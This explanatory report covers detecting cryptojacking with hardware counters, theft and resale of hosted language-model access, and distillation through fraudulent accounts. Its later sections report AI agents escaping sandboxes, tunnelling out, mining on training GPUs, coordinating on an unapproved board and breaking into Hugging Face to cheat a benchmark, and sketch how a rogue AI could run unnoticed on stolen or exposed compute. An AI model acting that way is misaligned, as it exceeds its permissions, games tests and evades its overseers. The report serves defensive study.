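Chipmakers added hardware counters to help programmers debug software. The counters can count events such as cache misses, completed instructions and the processor's wrong predictions about which way a program will branch. Das, Werner and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* that software must first choose which events to count. It can then read the counters at any time or have the processor interrupt it whenever a count reaches a threshold.

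A processor can count only a few events at once. Modern Intel chips can count four chosen events per core, plus three fixed ones. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists 196 available events on one Intel design, and 130 on an AMD design that can count six at a time. A detector that needs more events than the chip can count at once has to switch between them and estimate the counts it missed. This should work fairly well for a steady program such as a miner, but it may miss short bursts of activity.

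### Why mining leaves a pattern

A miner hashes at a fairly constant rate. In *An Application Agnostic Defense Against the Dark Arts of Cryptojacking*, Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues mined Monero on a desktop processor for more than two hours. The processor averaged 647 hashes per second and never fell below 564.

Hash functions scramble data with a few simple instructions that rotate or shift a string of bits, or combine two strings with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits differ. Monero mining executed 342 billion of these instructions in one hour, about 65 times as many as any ordinary application. The highest total among those was 5.2 billion, from a desktop program for Instagram.

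Much of that difference arose because the miner ran continuously, while the other applications spent much of the hour waiting for a user. When Lachtar and colleagues compared programs over an equal total number of instructions, two common hash functions executed only 3 and 3.5 times as many of the counted instructions as the highest-scoring program in a standard set of benchmarks. A busy cloud server would probably resemble the benchmarks more than the Instagram program, so the margin there may be much narrower than 65 to 1.

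Encryption software is harder still to distinguish from mining because it also shifts and XORs data, though it rarely rotates it. In a billion instructions, a common encryption algorithm executed three right rotations and a common hash function executed 89 million. Counting only rotations would separate the two very well, but a miner's author can replace each rotation with two shifts and another simple instruction. Lachtar and colleagues count rotations, shifts and XORs together so that this substitution doesn't hide the miner, but the combined count makes encryption look more like mining.

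Their method needs a new type of counter, which they tested in a simulated processor. Detectors for existing chips have to use less direct evidence. Each mining algorithm raises some counts more than others, and the differences build up as the algorithm repeats. Bitcoin's hash function, for example, mostly exercises the processor's calculating units, while Monero's makes heavy use of memory.

### Training a classifier

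Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, trained a classifier on data from existing hardware performance counters (the "HPC" in the title). A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, in this case into mining and other work. The team mined 11 cryptocurrencies, each with a different algorithm, on two laptops. For comparison, they ran 11 other tasks, most of them demanding, including video encoding, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation, a computer game and a conventional machine-learning program.

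The researchers recorded each miner and each task 50 times, for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, they read the counts for 28 events, four of them from the operating system rather than the processor. Each recording therefore contained 300 × 28 = 8,400 readings. They reduced the readings for each event to 12 statistics, such as the mean and the variance, which left 336 numbers per recording.

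Their best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers. The researchers trained the forest on a random 90% of the recordings and tested it on the other 10%, then repeated this ten times with a new random split each time. The forest made no errors on one laptop and was 99.9% accurate on the other. Five-second recordings worked nearly as well as 30-second ones.

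They also tested the classifier on miners that were not in its training data, by training it on one Bitcoin program and testing it on another. Accuracy was still about 99.7% or better, but only the Bitcoin recordings were new, and they made up about 1 in 22 of the total. Missing all of them would have lowered accuracy only to about 95%. Still, if the test data had the same mix, 99.7% accuracy means that the classifier detected at least about 93% of the recordings from the new program.

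The classifier worked on a second laptop with the same processor, but a profile from one processor model was useless on another. A cloud provider would therefore need to record a profile of every mining algorithm on every type of processor it rents out. Gangwal and colleagues consider this manageable, since chipmakers release a limited number of models and a new cryptocurrency's algorithm has to be public before anyone can mine the currency.

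The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. On the first laptop, the classifier never mistook an ordinary task for mining, but the experiment included only 11 such tasks, and the classifier had trained on recordings of all of them. Suppose that the 11 were a random sample of the programs people run in a cloud, and that a share p of all those programs would cause a false alarm. The chance that none of the 11 did so would be (1 − p)¹¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

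p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%.

With only 11 programs tested, a perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with false alarms from nearly a quarter of programs. The true share is probably far lower, but the sample is too small to show it. None of the 11 mainly hashed or encrypted data, and programs that do would have been a harder test.

### When mining moves to a graphics processor

Gangwal and colleagues tested mining only on ordinary processors. Pott and colleagues at the University of Lübeck also studied GPUs in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023). They first developed a way to choose the events that best reveal mining, in a set small enough for a consumer processor to count at once. Using these events, they detected mining on the processor with 96% accuracy.

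The same detector failed when the mining moved to a GPU. The processor then only hands out work and collects results, so its counters do not record the hashing. The researchers added measurements from the GPU, and the extended detector scored 99.86% on GPU mining. It slowed the computer negligibly, even when it monitored the whole system continuously.

So a detector has to measure the chip that does the mining. But a detector that works on a consumer's computer could succeed simply because the GPU is usually idle, so the result may not carry over to a cloud, where many GPUs run AI at close to full load for days. A cloud provider would need to know whether the detector can also distinguish mining from AI training, which other researchers have tried to recognise from telemetry.

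### The case against counters

Zhou and colleagues argue that counters cannot reliably distinguish malicious software of any kind from harmless software. They point out that ransomware encrypts a victim's files to extort money, but users may also encrypt their own files for privacy. The processor does similar work in both cases, and its counters do not record who holds the encryption key.

To test the idea, they collected 962 malicious and 962 harmless Windows programs. They ran each program 32 times for a minute, recorded six events, and trained six types of classifier. The best was again a random forest. In a test on programs it had not trained on, it detected 78.4% of the malicious ones, and 84.4% of the programs it flagged were malicious. Because the test contained equal numbers of both kinds, these figures also give the false-alarm rate:

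f = 0.784 × (1 − 0.844) / 0.844 ≈ 14.5%.

At that rate, the detector would flag about 190 of the 1,323 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation. Zhou and colleagues give a figure of 264, which they reached by taking a precision of 80% from earlier work and assuming that 20% of all the programs would be flagged. But a precision of 80% means that 20% of *flagged* programs are harmless. Even 190 is far too many for practical use. If one program in a thousand were malicious, only about 0.5% of the flagged programs would be malicious.

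They also ran two benchmark programs directly on a computer and then in a virtual machine on it. None of the events gave identical measurements, and most were only weakly correlated between the two. A classifier trained on recordings from a physical machine may therefore do badly with counts taken inside a virtual one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use counters in a cloud.

Das and colleagues examined the measurements themselves. One difficulty is non-determinism: the same program with the same input can produce different counts on different runs, for example because the operating system may interrupt it at different moments or place its data elsewhere in memory. Some counts are also consistently wrong. In one test, a program used a single repeating instruction to store a byte in memory a million times, and the counter recorded 253 instructions. In other tests, the processor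 counted an extra instruction each time the program touched a page of memory that wasn't ready.

Other programs can contaminate the counts as well. A processor core switches rapidly between programs, and its counters record events from all of them, so monitoring software has to save a program's counts at each switch and restore them when the program resumes. Das and colleagues found that one malicious program went through 11,735 switches in a minute. They trained classifiers with and without this precaution. Saving and restoring the counts raised the average F1-score from 87% to 89% when classifiers only had to separate malicious from harmless programs. When a decision tree had to identify which of 15 groups a program belonged to, the precaution raised the average F1-score by about 8 percentage points and the score for one group by 32 points.

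Few security researchers had dealt with these problems. Of 41 security papers that used counters, only four acknowledged non-determinism, and none tried to correct for the resulting error. Das and colleagues conclude that counters are "too fragile" to be the only evidence used by the kinds of security software they studied.

These errors probably matter less for mining. Das and colleagues were most concerned about detectors that depend on small differences, where a variation of 1–5% can cause mistakes. Mining changes some counts by much more than that. Gangwal and colleagues also found that their classifier still worked well when they gave it only the least informative 40% of its inputs. This suggests an error in a few counts would not have made it fail, though it may also mean that their 11 ordinary tasks were very easy to tell from mining.

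### How the choice of test data changes a score

Researchers usually divide their recordings at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets may then contain recordings of the same program, or readings taken moments apart. A classifier can do well on such a test by recognising particular programs or recording sessions, without learning much about mining in general.

Zhou and colleagues split their data in two ways. In the easier test, the classifier had trained on other recordings of the same programs. In the harder test, all the programs were new to it. Faieq and Rasheed (2026), in *Cybersecurity Approaches to Cryptojacking Detection*, compared a random split with a chronological one that trained on the earliest 70% of the data and tested on the rest. Their 95,312 observations were of ordinary telemetry, such as memory and disk use, and included no hardware counters. One of their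 classifiers was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two categories.

| Study and classifier | Measure | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, random forest, one split | F1-score | 84.84% | 81.29% |
| Same, average of 1,000 repeats | F1-score | 83.75% | 83.61% |
| Zhou and colleagues, neural network, one split | F1-score | 78.75% | 35.66% |
| Same, average of 1,000 repeats | F1-score | 74.00% | 73.69% |
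| Faieq and Rasheed, support vector machine | Detection rate | 99.93% | 79.70% |
| Faieq and Rasheed, neural network | Detection rate | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Faieq and Rasheed, random forest | Detection rate | 100% | 100% |

The neural network's fall to 35.66% in the first study came from only one division of the data. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times, scores varied more on new programs, but the averages for the two tests were almost the same. One reason for the similar averages may be that the malicious programs came from only 35 families, so a "new" program could still have close relatives in the training set. Leaving whole families out of the training set would have been a stricter test. The average scores were poor on both tests, so the main criticism of counters still holds.

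In the second study, the support vector machine missed 3 of 4,338 mining observations after the random split and 1,458 of 7,182 after the chronological one. It raised no false alarms in either test. In the chronological test, it still gave nearly every mining observation a higher score than any normal one, so a threshold lower than the one that suited the earlier data would have recovered most of the misses. A company that deployed this classifier would need recent, correctly labelled examples of mining to notice the problem and adjust the threshold.

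The study's perfect scores also deserve some suspicion. The random forest relied most on the amount of free disk space, and nine of its ten most important inputs described memory or disk use. Mining needs little disk space, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the machine or session that produced the mining data rather than the mining itself. A chronological split would not expose this if the same difference lasted throughout the recording. Testing on data from a different set of machines would be better, and Faieq and Rasheed recommend doing so.

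Evaluation practices may have improved since the early criticism. In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues say that many researchers have since avoided the shortcomings they identified. But similar problems affect detectors for cache side-channel attacks, in which a program steals secrets by observing how other programs use a shared cache. *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* (2024) reviews these detectors and finds that most of the promising results are unlikely to carry over to realistic use, and that the data and code behind the vast majority are unavailable.

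### Is mining an easier target?

A defender of counters could reply that the test by Zhou and colleagues was unfair, because malicious software can do almost anything and its purpose is what makes it malicious. A mining detector only has to recognise a particular calculation that the miner can't avoid, and it has a limited number of mining algorithms to learn. The success with unfamiliar Bitcoin miners supports this reply.

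The cache attacks show that a calculation can have a known effect on the hardware and still escape detection. The 2024 review describes a detector that performed about as well as published ones. When the researchers built the attack into a modified harmless program, the counts showed no statistically significant change. Zhou and colleagues had a similar result when they added ransomware to a text editor. The ransomware encrypted one file every five seconds, and the editor's normal activity masked its effect on the counters.

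Mining takes more work than these attacks because a miner's income is proportional to the number of hashes computed, while a spy needs to steal a key only once. To stay below the Instagram program's 5.2 billion instructions, the Monero miner would have had to run at about 1.5% of its normal speed, and few thieves would accept the resulting 98.5% loss of income.

A threshold works less well on a busy server. If legitimate programs there execute a third as many of these instructions as a miner at full speed, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would miss a miner running at less than a third of full speed. The thief would still keep up to a third of the income and could make up the difference with more machines. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) adds that miners can distort performance measurements by running other tasks at the same time. Slowing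 the miner and running other tasks both reduce the detection rate, but neither the Gangwal study nor the Lübeck abstract gives a figure for the reduction.

Counters therefore seem better suited to detecting mining than to detecting malicious software in general, mainly when the miner runs at full speed and the detector knows the processor type. But the objection about the encryption key applies to mining too, since the counts don't show whether the customer authorised the mining.

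### What is in use today

The best-documented deployment is Intel's Threat Detection Technology, which has included a mining detector since 2021. Microsoft builds it into its Defender security software and turns it on by default on compatible Windows computers. At the launch, Intel said the technology would reach millions of customers. Intel also supplies it to the security firm CrowdStrike. Intel says CrowdStrike uses it to scan memory and find attempts to exploit software flaws, but doesn't mention mining.

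According to Microsoft, mining's repeated mathematical operations push the processor's counts past a threshold, which triggers a signal. A classifier then checks whether the signal resembles mining. Defender combines the classifier's result with other evidence before it blocks a program, in line with the advice of Das and colleagues not to rely on counters alone.

Microsoft's *hardware based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes a mining program called Mehcrypt that hid its code inside Notepad, the Windows text editor. Defender blocked it after detecting both unusual processor activity and the insertion of code into another program. But overall processor use also jumped when the mining began, so that much simpler measurement might have raised the same suspicion.

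Microsoft reported in the same account that Defender was finding miners that misuse legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. That total covers all of Defender's detection methods, and Microsoft doesn't say how many cases depended on the counters. It also gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so readers can't judge from the figure how well the hardware method works.

Microsoft says the detector can find a miner inside a virtual machine from the host computer, without installing anything in the virtual machine. Cloud providers would want this ability, but the detector runs only on laptops, tablets and desktops. Microsoft lists server processors, including Intel's Xeon line, and Windows Server as unsupported, so the detector can't run on most of the machines that cloud companies rent out. Google's memory scan does use counters in a cloud, but only alongside other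 evidence.

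## Theft of access to hosted language models

Memory scans and hardware counters detect mining on machines the detector can inspect. In LLMjacking, the thief doesn't need to run anything on the victim's machines, because the hosted model runs on the provider's computers. LLMjacking is the closest existing case of unauthorized inference. If a rogue AI's developer sells access to the model it runs on, the AI could use stolen credentials to keep running on the developer's hosted copy without stealing its own weights.

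### From a stolen credential to a bill

Sysdig, the security firm that traced TeamTNT's earnings, coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024 and sells products that detect such attacks. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the first documented case. The intruders used a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, to break into a server and take cloud credentials from it. They used a script that could test credentials on ten AI services.

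On Amazon's model service, Bedrock, the intruders sent a deliberately invalid request to Anthropic's model Claude. The type of error showed whether the account could use the model, without the model having to produce any text. They also checked whether the account was recording prompts. Requests for the model then came from what appeared to be proxy software, which lets many people share a pool of credentials without seeing them. Brucato takes this as a sign that the intruders planned to sell access.

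Brucato doesn't report an actual bill but estimates the worst case. Bedrock's initial quota for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per minute in each region, and the average price was $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief who used the full quota in four regions all day would cost the victim

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

A real thief would probably not keep every region at its limit for a whole day. But newer models can cost more, and later victims have lost more than this.

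Usage can also rise suddenly. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that attackers usually made hundreds of Bedrock requests a day in the activity Sysdig monitored, but made 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024.

Google's incident responders found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations lost a total of $1 million before anyone cut off the thief's access, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) connects this case to Jet Night, a service that sold supposedly unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in charges. If those calls account for the whole sum, each cost nearly $2, which would suggest long prompts or an expensive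 model.

### The resale market

In January 2026 Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, described a more organised trade in stolen access. Cohen and Fogel (2026) believe their report, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, is the first public account of an LLMjacking marketplace with an identified operator, though they know the operator only by an alias.

Pillar had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated badly secured AI systems, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. (It gives an average of 972 a day, which would fit 36 days better.) The researchers describe three stages:

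1. Scanners search the internet for AI services that don't require a password.
2. Between two and eight hours later, on average, machines linked to the marketplace test what the scanners found. They try common placeholder passwords, list the available models and judge the quality of the answers.
3. The marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertises on the messaging services Discord and Telegram, and accepts PayPal as well as cryptocurrency.

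Cohen and Fogel aren't sure whether the marketplace runs its own scanners or uses the results of public scanning services.

Cohen and Fogel say the 35,000 sessions came from several groups, and that a separate campaign made up 60% of the traffic by late January. That campaign was looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools, and the researchers found no confirmed link between it and the marketplace operation. A honeypot also records only what attackers try on a decoy, so the session count doesn't show how many real victims the marketplace had or how much access it sold.

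The discounts suggest why the trade is attractive. A reseller charging 40–60% less than the provider earns 40–60 cents for every dollar of model use it steals, before its own costs. TeamTNT earned about 2 cents for every dollar it cost its victims, and Parks earned about 28 cents. The reseller earns more because it sells the same product as the provider, whereas a miner turns expensive computing into a small amount of cryptocurrency. A flat-rate service such as Jet Night may earn much less per dollar of stolen use if its customers use it heavily.

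Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking. Google has also seen some groups specialise in stealing access while others, which it calls "LLM Mixers", pool and resell it. In *LLMjacking*, a later account from Sysdig, Morin (2026) points out that buyers in such a market need no technical skill.

### What the call logs show

Tools that detect cryptominers are of little use against theft of access to hosted models. Google's memory scan inspects customers' virtual machines, but a hosted model runs on the provider's own servers, where a scan would find only the model the provider had installed. The same servers may process requests from a thief and a legitimate customer at the same time, so hardware counters and power readings can't distinguish their requests either. The thief's requests also go to the provider's ordinary address, which won't be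 on any list of mining pools.

The best remaining evidence is the record of calls to the model, which AWS keeps in two logs. The account log records the credential, time, source address, region and model for each call, and any error. The model invocation log, which customers must turn on themselves, adds the prompt, the answer and the number of tokens.

The first warning may be that someone has enabled a model. In the original case, the intruders looked for models that were already available, but within months Sysdig saw thieves trying to enable new ones. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several of Google's cases the victim had never activated the service. Any call to a model is suspicious in such an account. Calls from a new region are a weaker sign, since a legitimate customer may be expanding or looking for spare capacity.

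Tests of stolen credentials also leave traces. Brucato includes a detection rule that raises a warning when a call to a Bedrock model fails in the same way as the intruders' test. But programmers send invalid requests by mistake, so the rule could cause many false alarms at a company developing its own AI software. Thieves can also avoid the rule by testing keys with valid requests, which cause no error. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group in Google's report that tested stolen keys by requesting a single token of output. These requests cost almost nothing, and the victim's detection tools missed them.

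A rule can also become outdated when the provider changes its service. In 2024, AWS introduced a new way to call Bedrock models, and the account log records these calls under a different name. Sysdig saw attackers using the new method within 30 days. A rule that searched only for the old name would have missed those calls.

Thieves have a reason to avoid the invocation log, since it records their prompts. According to Brucato, the developers of the proxy software say it won't use any AWS credential from an account that logs prompts. Turning on the log might therefore deter some thieves as well as help to investigate others. Some intruders now disable the log instead. The account log still records that change and any later calls, but not the prompts. An unexplained change to the logging settings, followed by a surge in calls, is probably much stronger evidence than either event alone.

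Not every thief checks for the invocation log, so Sysdig could study many of their prompts. About 95% involved role-play, much of it sexual. In a sample of about 4,800 prompts, 80% were in English and 10% in Korean. Most companies would quickly recognise such prompts as someone else's. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot might not, because its own customers could write similar prompts. A rogue AI would be harder to identify this way if it used a software company's account to write code.

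A sudden increase in volume is easier to spot, and thieves try to obscure it. Sugue describes an intruder who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts (identities for programs rather than people) while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the calls. A detector that keeps a separate history for each identity would have little to compare these calls with, but one that adds up all the calls in the customer's account would still detect the increase.

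A reseller can also spread its customers' requests over many victims, and a rogue AI might not need much volume. If it processed 10,000 tokens a minute without stopping, it would use only 2% of the quota for one region in Brucato's estimate. At the price in that estimate, this would cost about $230 a day, which could easily go unnoticed on a large account's bill.

### Linking accounts that look harmless alone

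AWS recognised the 2025 mining campaign by comparing several customers' accounts, and AI companies can look for coordinated misuse of their models in the same way. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The report attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

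None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation about DeepSeek's employees to a US House committee.

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. The prompts could also look innocent. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such prompts were suspicious because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all targeted the same narrow ability.

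Anthropic also found links between the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. To work out who was behind each campaign, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of its traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

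Any one of these links can have an innocent explanation. Students at a university may share an internet address, a company may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, and users of a popular app may all send the same hidden instructions. A combination of links is usually more informative. If 1% of innocent accounts share an address with a suspicious group and 1% share a payment method with it, only 0.01% would share both, provided that the two are independent. In practice they often aren't, because coworkers may share an address, a card and a set of instructions, so the calculation would overstate the evidence against them.

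Abusers can make their accounts harder to link by using a reseller. Anthropic says the companies distilling its models bought access through proxy services, which replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot's campaign also used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic has responded with tools that look for coordinated accounts, and with stricter checks on the routes that fraudsters use most often, such as educational accounts. It also shares technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could help them recognise the same group when it moves to another service.

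Detecting most LLMjacking depends on a victim noticing a strange bill, but Anthropic found these campaigns in its own records. The account holders were the abusers, and the shared payment methods suggest that they paid for at least some of their use. This is encouraging for detecting a rogue AI that pays in full. Many copies working from similar instructions on different accounts could leave the same kind of pattern, though a single copy with one account probably would not.

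### Models that no provider watches

An organisation can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines or on rented ones. Programs such as Ollama and vLLM run the model and let other software send it prompts over a network. If the program is reachable from the internet and doesn't require a password, strangers can use the model without stealing a credential. Pillar's honeypot imitated such systems. Cohen and Fogel say that attackers start trying to exploit an exposed system within hours of its appearance in public scan results.

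No AI company sees these calls. If the machine is in a cloud, the provider sees a customer running the same model server as before, and a memory scan would find the software the customer installed. The bill may not reveal the unauthorized use either, because the owner already pays for the machine, though it would rise if the system automatically adds machines when demand increases. Otherwise the owner may notice only slower answers or a GPU that is busy at night.

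This leaves the owner's logs, if there are any. Cohen and Fogel recommend looking for attempts to log in with placeholder passwords, and for a single address that tries to reach several kinds of AI software. They also recommend limiting how many requests each user can make. Requiring a password would do more than any of these measures, and they expect it to stop opportunistic groups like the one they studied.

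When intruders use an exposed gateway that passes requests on to a paid model, the model's provider sees the calls, but they carry the gateway's credentials and come from its usual address, so they look like the owner's. The owner still has to recognise the extra use. Antipov mentions a flaw in one such gateway, LiteLLM, that allowed intruders to gain administrator privileges.

A rogue AI could use an exposed model without an account, a payment or a stolen key. It would be limited to whatever model the owner's machine could run, which might be much weaker than the one it started with. It could also lose access whenever the owner added a password or switched the machine off. These problems may not matter much if the AI only needs occasional help with a task.

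### Missing error rates

Sysdig, Pillar and Anthropic don't report detection or false-alarm rates for these cases. Their figures cover only the abuse they found, so Anthropic's 24,000 accounts could be nearly all of the fraudulent accounts involved in distillation or a small fraction of them. The single-token tests in Google's investigation are a confirmed miss, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

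The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for a provider with many customers. Suppose that a provider has 10 million innocent accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches all of the fraudulent ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag 10,000 innocent accounts, and its precision would be

24,000 / (24,000 + 10,000) ≈ 71%.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would flag 100,000 innocent accounts, and its precision would fall to about 19%. If only 24 accounts belonged to rogue AIs, even the better detector would flag more than 400 innocent accounts for each rogue one it caught.

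AI companies could partly measure for themselves how well they detect stolen access. To estimate the detection rate, a provider could have one team run a mock campaign without warning the investigators. To estimate how many flags are false alarms, it could have people review a random sample of flagged accounts. Counting successful appeals would take less work, but would miss innocent customers who moved to another provider instead of appealing.

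## Two cases of AI agents caught by ordinary security alerts

AI agents have also misused computers without anyone telling them to, once at a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and once at OpenAI. In both cases, ordinary security measures that were not designed to detect rogue AI raised the alarm.

Detection, escalation and attribution are separate tasks, and a company can succeed at one and fail at the others. Detection means a tool or a person notices a sign of abuse. Escalation means the sign reaches somebody who can stop the activity and treats it as urgent. Attribution means establishing who or what caused the activity.

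### ROME and the Alibaba firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the Alibaba-affiliated team built ROME, an open-source AI agent that writes and runs code. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that scored well. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

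The team met urgently after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

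The team then compared the alert times with its own telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which ROME used tools and ran code. The team found in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

Timing alone is weak evidence when many episodes run at once. Suppose that 1,000 tasks each run 10% of the time, at random. About 100 of them will be running at the moment of any one alert. The expected number that happen to be running at all of k separate alerts is

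1,000 × 0.1ᵏ,

which is 1 for three alerts and 0.01 for five. The repeated violations therefore made the source easier to find, though the team doesn't report how many there were. The logs were better evidence still, because they recorded what the agent did as well as when.

The team also describes two actions in more detail. In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, through which someone outside could send commands to the machine. Rules that block incoming traffic don't stop such a tunnel, because the connection starts from inside. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs the team had set aside for training. Neither tunnelling nor mining was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

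### Why ROME did it

The team infers from these events that the behaviour consisted of "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action serves some further goal, and money or a way out of the sandbox could serve many goals. But the team quotes none of the agent's reasoning, doesn't say where the cryptocurrency would have gone, and gives no evidence that the agent mined in order to obtain something.

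The agent may have had no such purpose. Language models learn from large amounts of text about running computers, in which tunnels are routine and mining instructions are easy to find. Reinforcement learning involves much trial and error, and the agent could have repeated a series of commands familiar from that text. If an episode that included mining happened to score well, training might then have reinforced the mining along with whatever earned the score.

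The agent could also have run somebody else's malicious code. Coding agents often install packages and run programs from public repositories, and a malicious package can mine cryptocurrency, probe a network or open a tunnel. The alerts would still have coincided with the agent's episodes, and the logs would have recorded the agent starting the program. The team writes that the agent initiated the relevant steps "proactively", which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A log excerpt with the actual commands might settle the question, but the account doesn't include one.

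The evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic is fairly good, but there is little evidence about why it took them. The account also omits the date, the amount mined and when the activity began, so outsiders can't work out how long the agent had been mining before the firewall flagged it.

This was an unauthorized workload on a legitimate account. The team was entitled to use the servers but had not authorized the mining. The firewall could flag the mining because it is a familiar abuse with recognisable network traffic. If ROME had used the same GPUs to run a second copy of itself, it would have had no reason to contact a mining pool. An attempt to probe the network might still have triggered an alert, but the extra GPU work would have been hard to notice on servers that were supposed to be training ROME.

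### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

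The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face believes they came to steal the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based largely on about 1,300 transcripts, concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged notes on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

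The following timeline combines the two companies' accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags a search of the internal network, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and begins repairs |
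| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to the agents |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
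| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related calls |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

METR's review of the transcripts supports the date on which the agents lost access to Hugging Face. The scope of the review did not include how OpenAI handled its own alerts, so that part of the timeline relies on OpenAI's account.

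Hugging Face at first described the episode less precisely. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the company later separated the roughly four and a half days of recovered activity from the two and a half days inside its own systems. The shorter period matters for judging Hugging Face's detection, because the company had little chance to notice what the agents did elsewhere.

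### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with AI of its own. Its security tools produce far more data than people can read, so a language model tries to separate signs of a real attack from the daily noise. The company says that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion.

Sorting of this kind helps because the individual signs of an intrusion can look trivial. In *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* ("17,000 actions: why didn't they wake the engineer on duty?"), the blogger knightmare (2026) imagines what an engineer might have seen on four separate systems: a connection to an unfamiliar address, a short-lived machine reading a password, a rarely used access token and a new program. Each might deserve only a low-severity alert, but it would be alarming if all four came from the same task.

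Escalation was the weak point. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several of Hugging Face's security layers produced signals, but the alerts weren't rated severe enough and nobody put them together during the attack. This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's statement that correlated signals exposed the intrusion. knightmare's account suggests that both could be true if the tools connected some of the signals but the result never reached the staff on call.

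The agents broke in on a Saturday and carried out 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions that day, or one every 11 seconds on average. Hugging Face announced the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that staff didn't respond until Monday, about two days after the break-in. The company has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

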